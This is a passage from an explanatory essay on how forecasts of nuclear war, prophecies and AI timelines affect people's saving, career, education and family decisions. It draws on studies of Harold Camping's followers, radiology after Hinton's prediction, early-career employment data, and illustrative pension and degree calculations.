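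Comparing individuals avoids some of these problems. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving at all, and they planned to save less. The link remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

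Fear of war could cause people to save less, since that effect is plausible and the link runs in the same direction in all three kinds of data. But a gloomy person may both expect war and see little point in saving, and a survey can measure gloom only roughly. Someone who has saved nothing may also use the thought of war as an excuse. Better evidence would come from following the same people while their fear rose or fell for reasons unrelated to their finances.

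### Five dollars now or $500 after the end of the world

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, taught that on 21 May 2011 God would take the saved up to heaven and leave everyone else to five months of torment. Family Radio, the network he ran, spent tens of millions of dollars publicizing the prediction. His followers believed money would be useless to them after that date, whether or not they were saved. Economists could therefore measure their belief by offering them money.

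*The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) analyses the choices of 23 Camping followers recruited outside his Bible study in the two weeks before the date. It compares them with 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but refuse to set a date for it. Each person saw a page of amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every one they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today.

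The smallest amount a person circled was their cutoff. Coin tosses decided whether the choice would count, and the researchers then drew a ball from a bag to set the later amount. If that amount was at or above the person's cutoff, they got a cheque for it that they could cash in four weeks. Otherwise they got $5 straight away. The cutoff had no effect on which ball came out, so participants had no reason to bargain, and a false cutoff could only leave them with the payment they liked less.

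The median Adventist had a cutoff of $7, an ordinary degree of impatience. Of the 23 followers, 22 refused even $500, and the other one wanted $200. To turn these choices into a probability, Augenblick and colleagues used the equation

5 = δ × p × V

where V is the cutoff, p is the chance that the world carries on, and δ is what a dollar in four weeks is worth today to someone who expects no apocalypse. The Adventists' median gives a δ of 5/7. With V at $500, p is 1.4%, so the typical follower was at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. Since most of them turned down the highest amount on offer, they may have been surer still.

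Other explanations are possible. A follower might have distrusted the researchers' cheques, although the Adventists evidently trusted them. Participants chose in private, so they had less reason to show off, but some may still have felt disloyal taking money dated after Judgment Day. About half of the people approached declined after reading the consent form. Some objected that the task resembled gambling or work on the Sabbath, so the strictest believers may be missing from the sample. The researchers also gave some participants a 6% chance that their choice would count and others a 50% chance, to test whether belief weakened when more money was at stake. They found no difference, but 23 people are too few to rule one out.

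The same arithmetic helps explain why most people who worry about AI don't behave like Camping's followers. The table shows how much someone who doesn't mind waiting would have to receive later to give up $100 now, depending on how likely they think it is that money will be worthless by then.

| Chance that money becomes worthless | Later amount worth $100 now |
|---|---|
| 10% | $111 |
| 50% | $200 |
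| 80% | $500 |
| 98.6% | About $7,100 |

A person who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe should ask for only 11% more. Outsiders wouldn't notice the difference, and a slightly better interest rate would cancel it. Behaviour changes noticeably only when someone is close to certain of catastrophe. Mowshowitz's point that worried people can sincerely keep paying into a pension therefore holds for someone who sees a 10% risk, but hardly for someone who sees a 90% risk.

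When 21 May passed quietly, members of an online forum about the prophecy began looking for errors in the calculation. Within hours the moderator proposed that the real deadline was midnight in Jerusalem, and when that passed too, someone pointed out that the new theory had ignored daylight saving time. The search continued until 23 May, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. AI forecasters have also changed their dates, but they have moved them both earlier and later, usually with published reasons that others can check.

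### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. According to the Australian magazine Inside Story, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten, and both deadlines have now passed.

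In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the reading of images from his advice to stop training people to do it. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction, but the advice also depended on hospitals, insurers and patients, about which he knew no more than other people.

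The prediction was partly right. By 2017 a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* why such results did not carry over to hospitals. A model's accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that wasn't in its training data. Most models look for one condition in one kind of scan, so a radiologist would need to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work.

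Even a model that read every scan perfectly would not do a radiologist's whole job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. (One of Mousa's readers objects that many radiologists now work from home and read scans almost exclusively.) Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers in the United States, pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and some malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Making imaging cheaper and faster has also tended to increase its use. Between 2000 and 2008, while hospitals were replacing film with digital systems, imaging per insured American rose by 60%.

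The next table shows how radiologists were doing a decade after Hinton's talk. The figures come from Mousa, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026), and *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), a blog post by Synthesis Health, which sells radiology software.

| Measure (United States) | Figure |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years |
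| Average pay, 2025 | $520,000 or $571,000, depending on the survey |
| Job advertisements, May 2026 | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days |
| Training places in diagnostic radiology | 1,208 in 2025 and 1,241 in 2026 |
| Training places filled | 98.4% in 2025 and 97.6% in 2026 |

Inflation accounts for most of the rise in radiologists' pay. By Mousa's lower figure, they earned 48% more in 2025 than in 2015, but prices rose by roughly 36% over the same period, which leaves a real increase of about 9%. In June, Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) covered a report that found the shortage of radiologists real but smaller and more local than people had believed. Even so, employers are plainly looking for more radiologists.

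### The students who were put off

Many medical students took the forecast seriously. In *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, almost half of those surveyed said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. This overstates the effect, because most medical students were never going to become radiologists. In *Western Australian medical students’ attitudes towards artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 22 of the 48 students who wrote a comment on the subject said they weren't interested in radiology regardless of AI. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 476 students in Saudi Arabia, only 34 of whom had radiology as their first choice.

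Students who had been considering radiology are a better guide. A Canadian survey of 322 students found that AI had discouraged about one in six of those interested from applying. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* reports that 26 of 101 students in São Paulo had considered radiology and 11 of those had dropped the idea because of AI, which is a large share of a very small group. Nearly two thirds of the São Paulo students also said that they didn't know much about the new AI technologies, so some had ruled out a career based only on what they had heard.

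All of these surveys record intentions, and a student who feels discouraged in the fourth year may still apply in the sixth. The health-careers company Marit Health claims that Hinton's prediction caused the shortage of radiologists. Its own figures don't support this, since applications were lowest in 2015, the year before he spoke. Radiology training in the United States also takes five or six years, so students who stayed away in 2017 would not have reduced the number of radiologists until about 2022. Nearly all the training places were full in 2025 and 2026. If that was also true in the years after the talk, other applicants took the places of discouraged students, and the number of radiologists hardly changed.

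So believing Hinton probably did harm mainly to individuals. A student who had wanted to be a radiologist and chose another specialty gave up a career that now pays very well, though other doctors also earn good incomes. Someone who ignored him and began training in 2017 has been qualified for only a few years and may work until the 2050s, so AI could still make that choice look bad.

Someone choosing a career today would be mistaken to conclude that nobody will pay them to do a job just because AI will be able to do one of its tasks. The radiology students needed to know how much of the job the task made up, who was allowed to sign the report, and whether cheaper scans would mean more scans. They could have learned a good deal about all three in 2016 without having any view on the future of deep learning.

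But radiology is one occupation, and people tell its story so often because the forecast failed. Machines have taken over much of the work elsewhere. Mousa notes that they already make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, where no law requires a licensed person and a single mistake rarely does much harm. The radiology models were also narrow. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, concludes that most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run, but only as long as AI doesn't become something like AGI. If forecasts of AGI are right, that condition will fail. Licensing and insurance rules would still slow automation, but the argument about the other 64% of a radiologist's time would be much weaker.

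### Savings and degrees since 2025

Stories that AI researchers have stopped saving for retirement come largely from one article, Matteo Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in *The Atlantic* in August 2025, which named two people. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Wong that he doesn't put money into his 401(k), an American workplace pension, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, reasoned similarly, but he also expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on the money. The website Futurism then ran a headline about "AI experts" in general. Both men lead organisations that warn about extinction, so their views are poor evidence of what people in the field generally do.

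Their decision costs them something if they are wrong, so it is better evidence of belief than an interview answer. It is weaker evidence than the followers' refusal of $500, because the followers chose privately, whereas someone who campaigns against superintelligence has a public reason to live consistently with the message. A person who skips one kind of account may also have other savings.

Accounts of students leaving university come mostly from a *Forbes* article by Victoria Feng, also from August 2025. One student had left MIT because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate, and another had left Harvard to work on AI safety. Both took jobs at organisations that work on AI risk. Students have left university to found technology companies for decades, and an attractive job offer may also be reason enough to leave, so we can't tell how much forecasts influenced these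 decisions. A handful of cases at two universities also doesn't show that leaving has become common.

Enrolment figures cover many more students, but it is harder to infer students' reasons from them. In autumn 2025, 62% of the departments that answered a survey by the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computer science departments, reported lower undergraduate enrolment in computing. Some students may have avoided the subject because they believed AI would write the software. Others may have noticed that recent graduates were struggling to find work, and some moved to new degrees in AI.

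People who write about their plans on forums mostly describe smaller changes, as Jeff Kaufman and the doctor from India did. They read about AI timelines for pleasure, so if they mostly carry on as before, the general public has probably changed less. The posts may be unrepresentative, though, because contented people with ordinary routines may be less likely to post, and anyone who made a ruinous bet may prefer not to mention it.

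### Worry without a change of plan

Polls show the same gap between belief and action on a larger scale. When half of Americans told Gallup there was at least an even chance of a world war, people kept taking out thirty-year mortgages. Today, LEAP's public sample sees a serious risk of an AI disaster, but few Americans treat technology as a leading political issue. Many ESPAI respondents also saw a real risk of extinction, yet nearly all the respondents were helping to build AI. Some of them, however, were working on making it safer.

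None of these polls asked people whether they had changed their savings or plans, so the evidence of inaction is indirect. Some respondents may have changed nothing because they don't believe the number they gave. Others may believe it but, like Kaufman, see little they could usefully change at home. A 10% risk may also have led to changes too small to see, as in the table above.

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* reports an experiment on whether hearing such forecasts affects people's views. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults short texts about AI and jobs. They randomly chose whether a participant read that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read the forecasts expected automation somewhat sooner, but a nearer date did little to increase their worry about losing their own jobs or their support for policies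 such as retraining or a basic income.

Participants were assigned at random, so gloomy people were as likely to read about 2060 as about 2026, which rules out the problem that weakens the nuclear studies. But the treatment was very mild. Participants read one short text from strangers and answered straight away. Most had not yet seen AI do anything that threatened their work. A worker who hears the same forecast every week from colleagues whose tasks are disappearing might respond quite differently. Nobody seems to have run a longer experiment that gives forecasts to a random half of a group of workers or students and compares the two halves' pension contributions and course choices a year later.

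## Decisions about saving, study, work and family

How much a given probability matters to a decision depends on how long the decision takes to bring its benefits, how hard it is to undo, and how much its value differs between possible futures.

| Decision | Usual time until it pays off | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Pension contribution at 35 | About 30 years | Possible, at a cost |
| Four-year degree | About nine years | A student can stop after any year but doesn't get the money back |
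| New job | Months to a few years | Fairly easy, though the old job may be gone |
| Buying a home | Several years | Slow and expensive |
| Having a child | Partly at once, partly over decades | Impossible |

The calculations below use round, assumed figures to show how a person might reason about such choices. They aren't financial advice, which would have to account for the person's taxes, debts and dependants.

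### Saving when the money may not matter

Suppose a 35-year-old sees a 40% chance that savings will be useless when she is 65, because by then everyone will be either rich or dead. That is an assumption, and it should usually be lower than her probability of AGI, since AGI could arrive and leave people still needing money. Each dollar she saves has a 60% chance of being useful. Spread evenly over 30 years, the risk leaves

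0.6^(1/30) = 0.983

of the money's value each year, so it works like an extra discount of about 1.7% a year. If her investments return 5% after inflation, she should treat them as returning about 3.2%. Many savers already lose 1% a year to fund fees and still find a pension worthwhile.

An employer's contribution can outweigh the whole discount. If her employer adds a dollar for every dollar she pays in, a 60% chance of using the resulting two dollars is worth $1.20 before any returns. If the employer adds only 50 cents, the figure is 90 cents, and she needs some investment growth to come out ahead. The discount also shrinks as retirement gets closer. The office worker who turns 65 in 2039 has 13 years to go, so at the same yearly rate the discount on her savings would be only about 20% rather than 40%.

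One rule for how much to save comes from *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a draft post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, then save that percentage of what they would normally save. At 60%, someone who would normally save 15% of her income would save 9%. The post's author suspects that this is a little too low, and a textbook calculation agrees. Assume that a 1% rise in spending is worth the same to a person whether she is rich or poor. If she would normally save a share s of her income, and savings matter with probability q, her best share is

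qs / (1 − s + qs)

which gives 9.6%. It is above 9% because cutting her savings also makes her poorer in retirement, when each remaining dollar would be worth more to her.

### If wages fall and capital matters more

Futures in which AI makes everyone rich or dead reduce the value of savings, but savings become more valuable if AI takes people's jobs and nobody replaces their income. The forum post makes an exception to its rule for people who expect AI to automate their job soon. Suppose the 35-year-old keeps her 40% chance that savings won't matter, gives 45% to an ordinary future, and gives 15% to one in which she has lost most of her earnings. If a saved dollar is worth v times as much as usual in that last future, its expected value is

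0.45 × 1 + 0.15 × v

This reaches 1 when v is about 3.7, and she then has no reason to save less than normal. Under the same assumption about spending, a dollar is worth 3.7 times as much to someone living on about 27% of her usual budget. A person who lost her salary with little saved could easily have to live on that little.

The office worker's 44% is the chance that AI will be able to do her work. It is more relevant to the risk that she loses earnings than to the risk that her savings become useless, so it is, if anything, a reason to save more.

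Economists have modelled how whole populations would save if they expected transformative AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, whose work on interest rates came up earlier, assumed that such people would save less. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, added the possibility that wealth determines who controls the AI. In this model AI replaces all human labour as soon as it arrives, and households divide its earnings according to how much capital they own at that moment. If all the other households are alike, one household's share, relative to the average, is

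(own capital / average capital)^λ

where λ sets how much wealth counts. At λ = 0 everyone gets the same share. At λ = 1 a household that is 10% richer than the others gets 10% more, and at λ = 4 it gets 46% more.

When λ is 0, households save so little that they consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years. When λ is 1, they start by saving about 80% of output. The one-year interest rate rises from about 3% to 10% using Ajeya Cotra's AI dates, or 16% using those from Metaculus. Each household saves more to get ahead of the others, but none gains an advantage because they all do the same.

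Maresca admits that these saving rates are extreme. The model also assumes 30% annual productivity growth after AI arrives. Real bond yields at the start of 2026 were far below its predictions, so few investors seem to be saving to compete for control of AI. In the model, a person who saved more while others didn't would get ahead, but only because Maresca assumes that wealth buys control of AI. The model is mainly useful for showing that people with the same timelines can have reason to save more or to save less, depending on who they think will own AI.

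Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, has given reasons to save more and reasons to think saving may matter less. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in May 2026, he argued that if people survive the arrival of AGI, the world may be so rich that an ordinary person's needs are met even with much greater inequality. But in 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, written in 2025, he also saw a case for saving more, so that people depend less on the government to share out the gains.

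People's choice of investments matters as well as how much they save. One reader of the forum post expects AI shares to return a thousandfold and plans to buy them as a hedge against losing work. This makes some sense for an office worker, because the shares would probably do well in some of the futures where she loses her job. But a broad American index fund already holds large stakes in the biggest AI companies, and nobody knows which firms will keep the profits. For an employee of an AI company, the shares add risk, because she could lose her job and her savings in the same crash.

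### Getting at the money early

Some people avoid pensions because they may want the money before they are old. How easily they can get it early depends on the country. In Britain, most people can't withdraw money from a private pension before 55, or 57 from 2028. American rules are looser. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, people who withdraw money from a retirement account before 59½ generally pay income tax on it plus an extra 10%, but there are many exceptions to the extra tax.

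| Reason for withdrawing early | Limit without the extra 10% tax | Workplace plan, such as a 401(k) | Individual account (IRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency expenses | $1,000, once a year | Yes | Yes |
| Birth or adoption | $5,000 per child | Yes | Yes |
| First home | $10,000 | No | Yes |
| Higher education | The qualifying costs | No | Yes |
| Regular payments based on life expectancy | Set by a formula | Yes | Yes |
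| Leaving the employer at 55 or later | None | Yes | No |

The extra tax on early withdrawals is often smaller than people fear. Suppose a worker pays 22% income tax and her employer matches her 401(k) contributions in full. If she takes a dollar as pay, she keeps 78 cents. If she puts it into the 401(k) and withdraws it early, she pays 32% on two dollars and keeps $1.36. Without the match she would keep only 68 cents, so skipping the 401(k) would make sense if she expected to need the money almost at once. Some employers take back their contributions from people who leave within a few years, and some plans don't let current employees withdraw.

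Jeff Kaufman mostly ignores AI in his household planning. His post *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) recommends that people who avoid retirement accounts because of short timelines consider a Roth account, which they fund with money they have already paid income tax on. They can later move a Roth 401(k) into a Roth IRA and withdraw their own contributions without further tax or penalty. An IRS tax tip (2018) confirms that the extra 10% tax doesn't apply to contributions that have already been taxed. The investment gains are harder to withdraw, although some ways to do so become available after five years.

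Kaufman adds that US law protects roughly the first $1.5 million in retirement accounts if the owner goes bankrupt, and that means-tested public benefits programs generally don't count these accounts. Both protections would help someone who has been out of work for a long time, a possibility a worried saver should prepare for. He doesn't recommend the accounts for money people will need soon, such as a deposit on a house.

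### Spending sooner, housing and debt

The forum post questions the advice to hurry through a wish list, because most things on it should become easier and cheaper if AI goes well. That is true of a stay in a luxury hotel, but a 50-year-old who postpones a long mountain walk, or a year near an elderly parent, may lose the chance however AI develops.

Some people spend their savings sooner to help others. Kaufman and his wife had given away half their income since 2014, but in 2025 they drew on their savings to donate 81%. He explains in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* that they think little time is left to keep very powerful AI from being disastrous. His case for retirement accounts still applies to the money a donor keeps, but it doesn't determine how much to keep. A donor who expects AGI in 2045 would have much less reason to hurry.

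A home is useful in almost every future, but it ties up cash and makes it harder to move for work. In *Personal AI Planning* Kaufman says he might prefer renting if his family didn't already own their home. Buyers can reduce the risk by keeping more cash. A couple with $100,000 and housing costs of $3,000 a month could cover about three months of those costs after putting down $90,000, or a year after putting down $60,000, even if the larger loan raised their payments somewhat. Banks are reluctant to lend against a house to an owner who has just lost a job, so the couple can't count on borrowing the deposit back.

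If expectations about AI push up interest rates, borrowers with fixed rates will be better off than those with variable rates, though higher rates also tend to lower house prices. Paying off low-interest debt early brings a certain return, but the money is then no longer available in an emergency.

### A degree that may lose its value

Suppose a four-year degree costs $160,000, including the pay a student gives up, and afterwards raises her pay by $30,000 a year. She needs 5.3 years of the higher pay to recover the cost. Without discounting, she breaks even a little over nine years after she starts, or around the beginning of 2037 if she starts in autumn 2027.

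AI could remove the premium before then. If it vanished three years after she graduated, she would have lost $70,000, and if it lasted ten years she would have gained $140,000. To combine such cases, assume that the premium has the same chance h of vanishing for good each year, starting now. Over a 40-year career, the expected extra pay is

$30,000 × [(1 − h)⁵ + (1 − h)⁶ + … + (1 − h)⁴⁴]

The powers start at 5 because the first year of higher pay is the fifth year after she starts. The table uses probabilities the office worker considered for 2039: 25% from LEAP, her combined 44%, and 78% from the trend-based forecast.

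| Chance the premium has vanished by the end of 2039 | Chance each year | Expected extra pay | After the $160,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $1,200,000 | +$1,040,000 |
| 25% | 2.2% | $721,000 | +$561,000 |
| 44% | 4.4% | $458,000 | +$298,000 |
| 78% | 11.0% | $151,000 | −$9,000 |

The degree breaks even at about 77%, so only someone who largely accepts the trend-based forecast would skip it for financial reasons. At 44%, the gain is $298,000, but discounting future money by 3% a year cuts that to about $126,000, and there is a one in three chance that the premium disappears before the degree has paid for itself.

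The table probably overstates the danger in one respect, because it is based on the premium disappearing as soon as AI can do the work, and employers usually take years to adopt a technology. It may also understate the danger, because the premium is the difference between two wages and could shrink because plumbers earn more, even if graduates earn no less. Costs and premiums also vary widely between subjects and countries. If a degree costs $40,000 in total, only 16 months of the same premium would pay for it.

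A student can decide one year at a time whether to continue her degree. After three years she has spent $120,000, which she can't recover by leaving. Finishing costs another $40,000, which 16 months of higher pay would cover, so she should usually finish even if she regrets having started. A first-year student has much more to gain from stopping and should check each summer whether employers are still hiring graduates in her field.

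### What has happened to young workers

Economists now disagree about whether these employers are hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of a problem. It used records from the American payroll company ADP to follow the same set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with or do, and compared employment in them since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

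Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, so these data show no mass job losses from AI.

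Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Employment in some of the exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is smaller after controlling for education, and smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

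Other studies have mixed results. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites work by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD that, between them, found no distinct drop in junior hiring since language models spread and no increase in unemployment. It also cites Lambert and Schindler, who found that the apparent effect of AI was considerably weaker in some settings when they controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for remote work, partly with data from Lambert and Schindler, and still found a gap.

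Studies of firms that adopt AI contradict each other more directly. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum identified AI adopters from job advertisements and found that these firms had cut early-career hiring by 22% since 2023, according to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). But the payments company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs examined AI spending at more than 21,000 American firms and found that the number of entry-level employees at the biggest spenders grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted AI. The economist Anders Humlum cites this result in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) as a reason to doubt that AI is shutting young people out of jobs.

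The 12% is weak evidence that AI creates junior jobs, because fast-growing companies tend to buy new software and hire people at the same time. The 22% has a similar weakness, since firms that advertise for AI specialists may differ from others in many ways. Comparing occupations, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do, avoids this problem but can make it hard to separate AI's effects from those of anything else that changes office work.

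Two American policy groups doubt that AI explains why graduates are struggling. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees, although those without are much less exposed to AI. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* argues that the timing doesn't fit, because recent graduates had been losing ground for years and only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023.

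These points count strongly against blaming AI for all of the weakness in the job market, but they don't explain why young people in exposed occupations have done worse than young people in other occupations. Unemployment figures could also miss the change, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead is counted as employed, though she may earn much less than she expected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study that found a small effect on writers. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one freelance platform had declined by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

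Whatever the cause, getting a first job in an occupation exposed to AI has become harder. A student choosing a subject needs to know the cause to judge whether it will get easier again, because a slump usually ends, whereas AI will probably keep improving. If finding a graduate job takes a year longer than expected, the degree in the example above pays for itself a year later.

The evidence favours caution about leaving a job. If occupations exposed to AI shrink mainly because firms stop hiring, an experienced worker who resigns gives up the position that has so far protected her and has to compete for scarce openings. But the payroll data end in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and may not show what firms will do with current models.

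### Choosing work that AI makes more valuable

Todd begins his advice by observing that automating part of a job can raise demand for the rest of it. After cash machines arrived, the average American bank branch went from 21 tellers to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for about two decades. For the total to rise, the number of branches had to grow by more than 60% (21/13 = 1.62). The remaining tellers spent more time talking to customers. Teller employment fell only later, when online banking replaced visits to branches.

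AI's effect on the number of jobs in a field depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If AI lets one person do the work of two, the number of jobs holds steady only if customers buy twice as much. Todd thinks people would take far more holidays if holidays became much cheaper, but most people need their accounts done only once a year. The same gain in productivity is therefore a greater threat to accountants than to a travel company's staff.

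In an article for 80,000 Hours, Todd looks for skills that are hard for AI, that companies need in order to use AI, that produce something people want much more of, and that others can't learn quickly. Customers at an expensive restaurant want a human waiter, but many people could learn the job, which limits the pay. Electricians who work on data centres in Virginia have already had large pay rises because training more of them takes years. Todd also recommends managing people, building trust with an audience, knowing how to get things done in government and, above all, using AI to solve real problems. He warns against long training periods and routine office work, and he favours small or growing organisations.

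Todd's reasoning about demand is more durable than his list of what AI can't do. His 2025 article describes AI as able to handle software tasks that take a person about an hour, and METR now puts the figure at about a working week. Todd also mentions that researchers predicted in 2015 that social skills would resist automation, and that therapy chatbots later became popular. Anyone who picks a career because AI is currently bad at it is making another forecast about AI's abilities. Rules about who may sign a document, or customers' preference for a human, may change more slowly than those abilities.

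Physical work is a common recommendation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) averages several estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI. Jobs with above-median pay and below-median exposure were most common in physical work, followed by social and investigative occupations. These rankings depend on the method, and an older one based on patents had rated engineering as highly exposed. High exposure also doesn't always mean less work, as the bank tellers' case shows.

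Todd would not tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber. If an office job paid $100,000 and plumbing paid $60,000, and office pay fell by 3% a year while plumbers' pay rose by 3%, the two wages would cross after about eight and a half years. The plumber's total earnings would take roughly twice as long to catch up. He suggests the student look for office work that relies more on judgement, management or social skills. For someone already undecided between university and a trade, he thinks the case for the trade is stronger than it used to be.

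The change could also come quickly after seeming slow. If AI can do 0.5% of a job this year and its share grows eightfold each year, it will do 4% next year, 32% the year after, and nearly all of the job a year later. A worker who waits until AI can do a tenth of her tasks might have little more than a year left to respond. Todd's eightfold growth is at the fast end of what he sees in benchmarks, and ordinary jobs have usually changed much more slowly. Still, the example is a good reason to learn the tools before they become a threat.

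Beyond that point, small changes in an economic model's assumptions lead to very different forecasts. In one model by Epoch AI, wages rise about tenfold as AI spreads, then collapse in the late 2030s once machines can do every task. If people are still needed for 1% of tasks, wages keep rising and everyone moves into those tasks. Todd doesn't know which outcome is more likely, but he thinks the next step is the same because in both cases, skills that AI can't yet replace first become more valuable for some years.

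Some of his advice is for people who want to influence how AI turns out, which is the main purpose of 80,000 Hours. He considers three cases: AI research is automated within a couple of years, it is automated in the early 2030s, or progress plateaus for decades. Established professionals can concentrate on the earliest case because they can already help. A student who has just started university could do little by 2029, so he thinks she should usually build skills for the early 2030s. An office worker who mainly wants a secure income has no reason to share this urgency, though she can likewise ask how much another few years of training would improve her position.

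### Children and health

Forecasts help much less with the decision to have a child. Suppose two couples both score having a child at +100 if life stays fairly normal. One scores it at −20 if an AI catastrophe happens during the child's life, because they think the good years would still nearly make up for the loss. The other scores it at −500. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the first couple should have a child as long as

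100(1 − p) − 20p > 0

which is true for any p below 83%. For the second couple the limit is about 17%. These scores are invented, but real couples differ at least as much. ESPAI's respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.2% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The first couple would decide the same way at either figure. The second would change their minds between the two, but they would also change them if they revised −500 to −300, which raises their limit to 25%. Few people could defend one of those scores over the other. Thinking about what they value would probably help them more than a better forecast would.

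In *Personal AI Planning*, Kaufman lists questions he would ask if he were deciding about having children again. One is how much of the wish for a child is about the distant future, such as grandchildren or pride in the adult the child becomes, and how much is about raising the child. Someone who mostly looks forward to life with a small child gets much of that within a few years, even if AI timelines are short. Kaufman would also consider whether children conceived a few years later might benefit from embryo selection or genome editing, and how he would feel if he never became a parent. These considerations could lead a person to have children earlier or later.

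Waiting to have a child is worthwhile only if the couple is likely to learn something that would change their decision. In three years they will know whether the AI Futures Project was right about 2027, but if it was wrong, forecasts of AGI may still be spread over several decades. By then, a couple already close to 40 may no longer be able to have a child.

Parents can't do much to prepare a child for a particular occupation. A child born in 2027 will probably start work in the late 2040s, after ESPAI's 50% date for HLMI and close to LEAP's conditional median for AGI. For a teenager, Kaufman would look at what the law allows AI to do in a field and whether the parts of the work they enjoy are likely to remain. Parents can look into both without settling on a date for HLMI or AGI.

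Health is easier to plan for, because most precautions help whether AI progress is slow or fast. Treating high blood pressure or giving up smoking is worth doing if medicine improves at its usual pace. It may be worth even more if AI speeds medicine up, since people must live long enough to benefit from new treatments. The decision is harder when a treatment is unpleasant now and helps only later, as with Kaufman's sore joints. Waiting a few years in case a better operation comes along is reasonable for a mild cataract but not for a suspicious lump.
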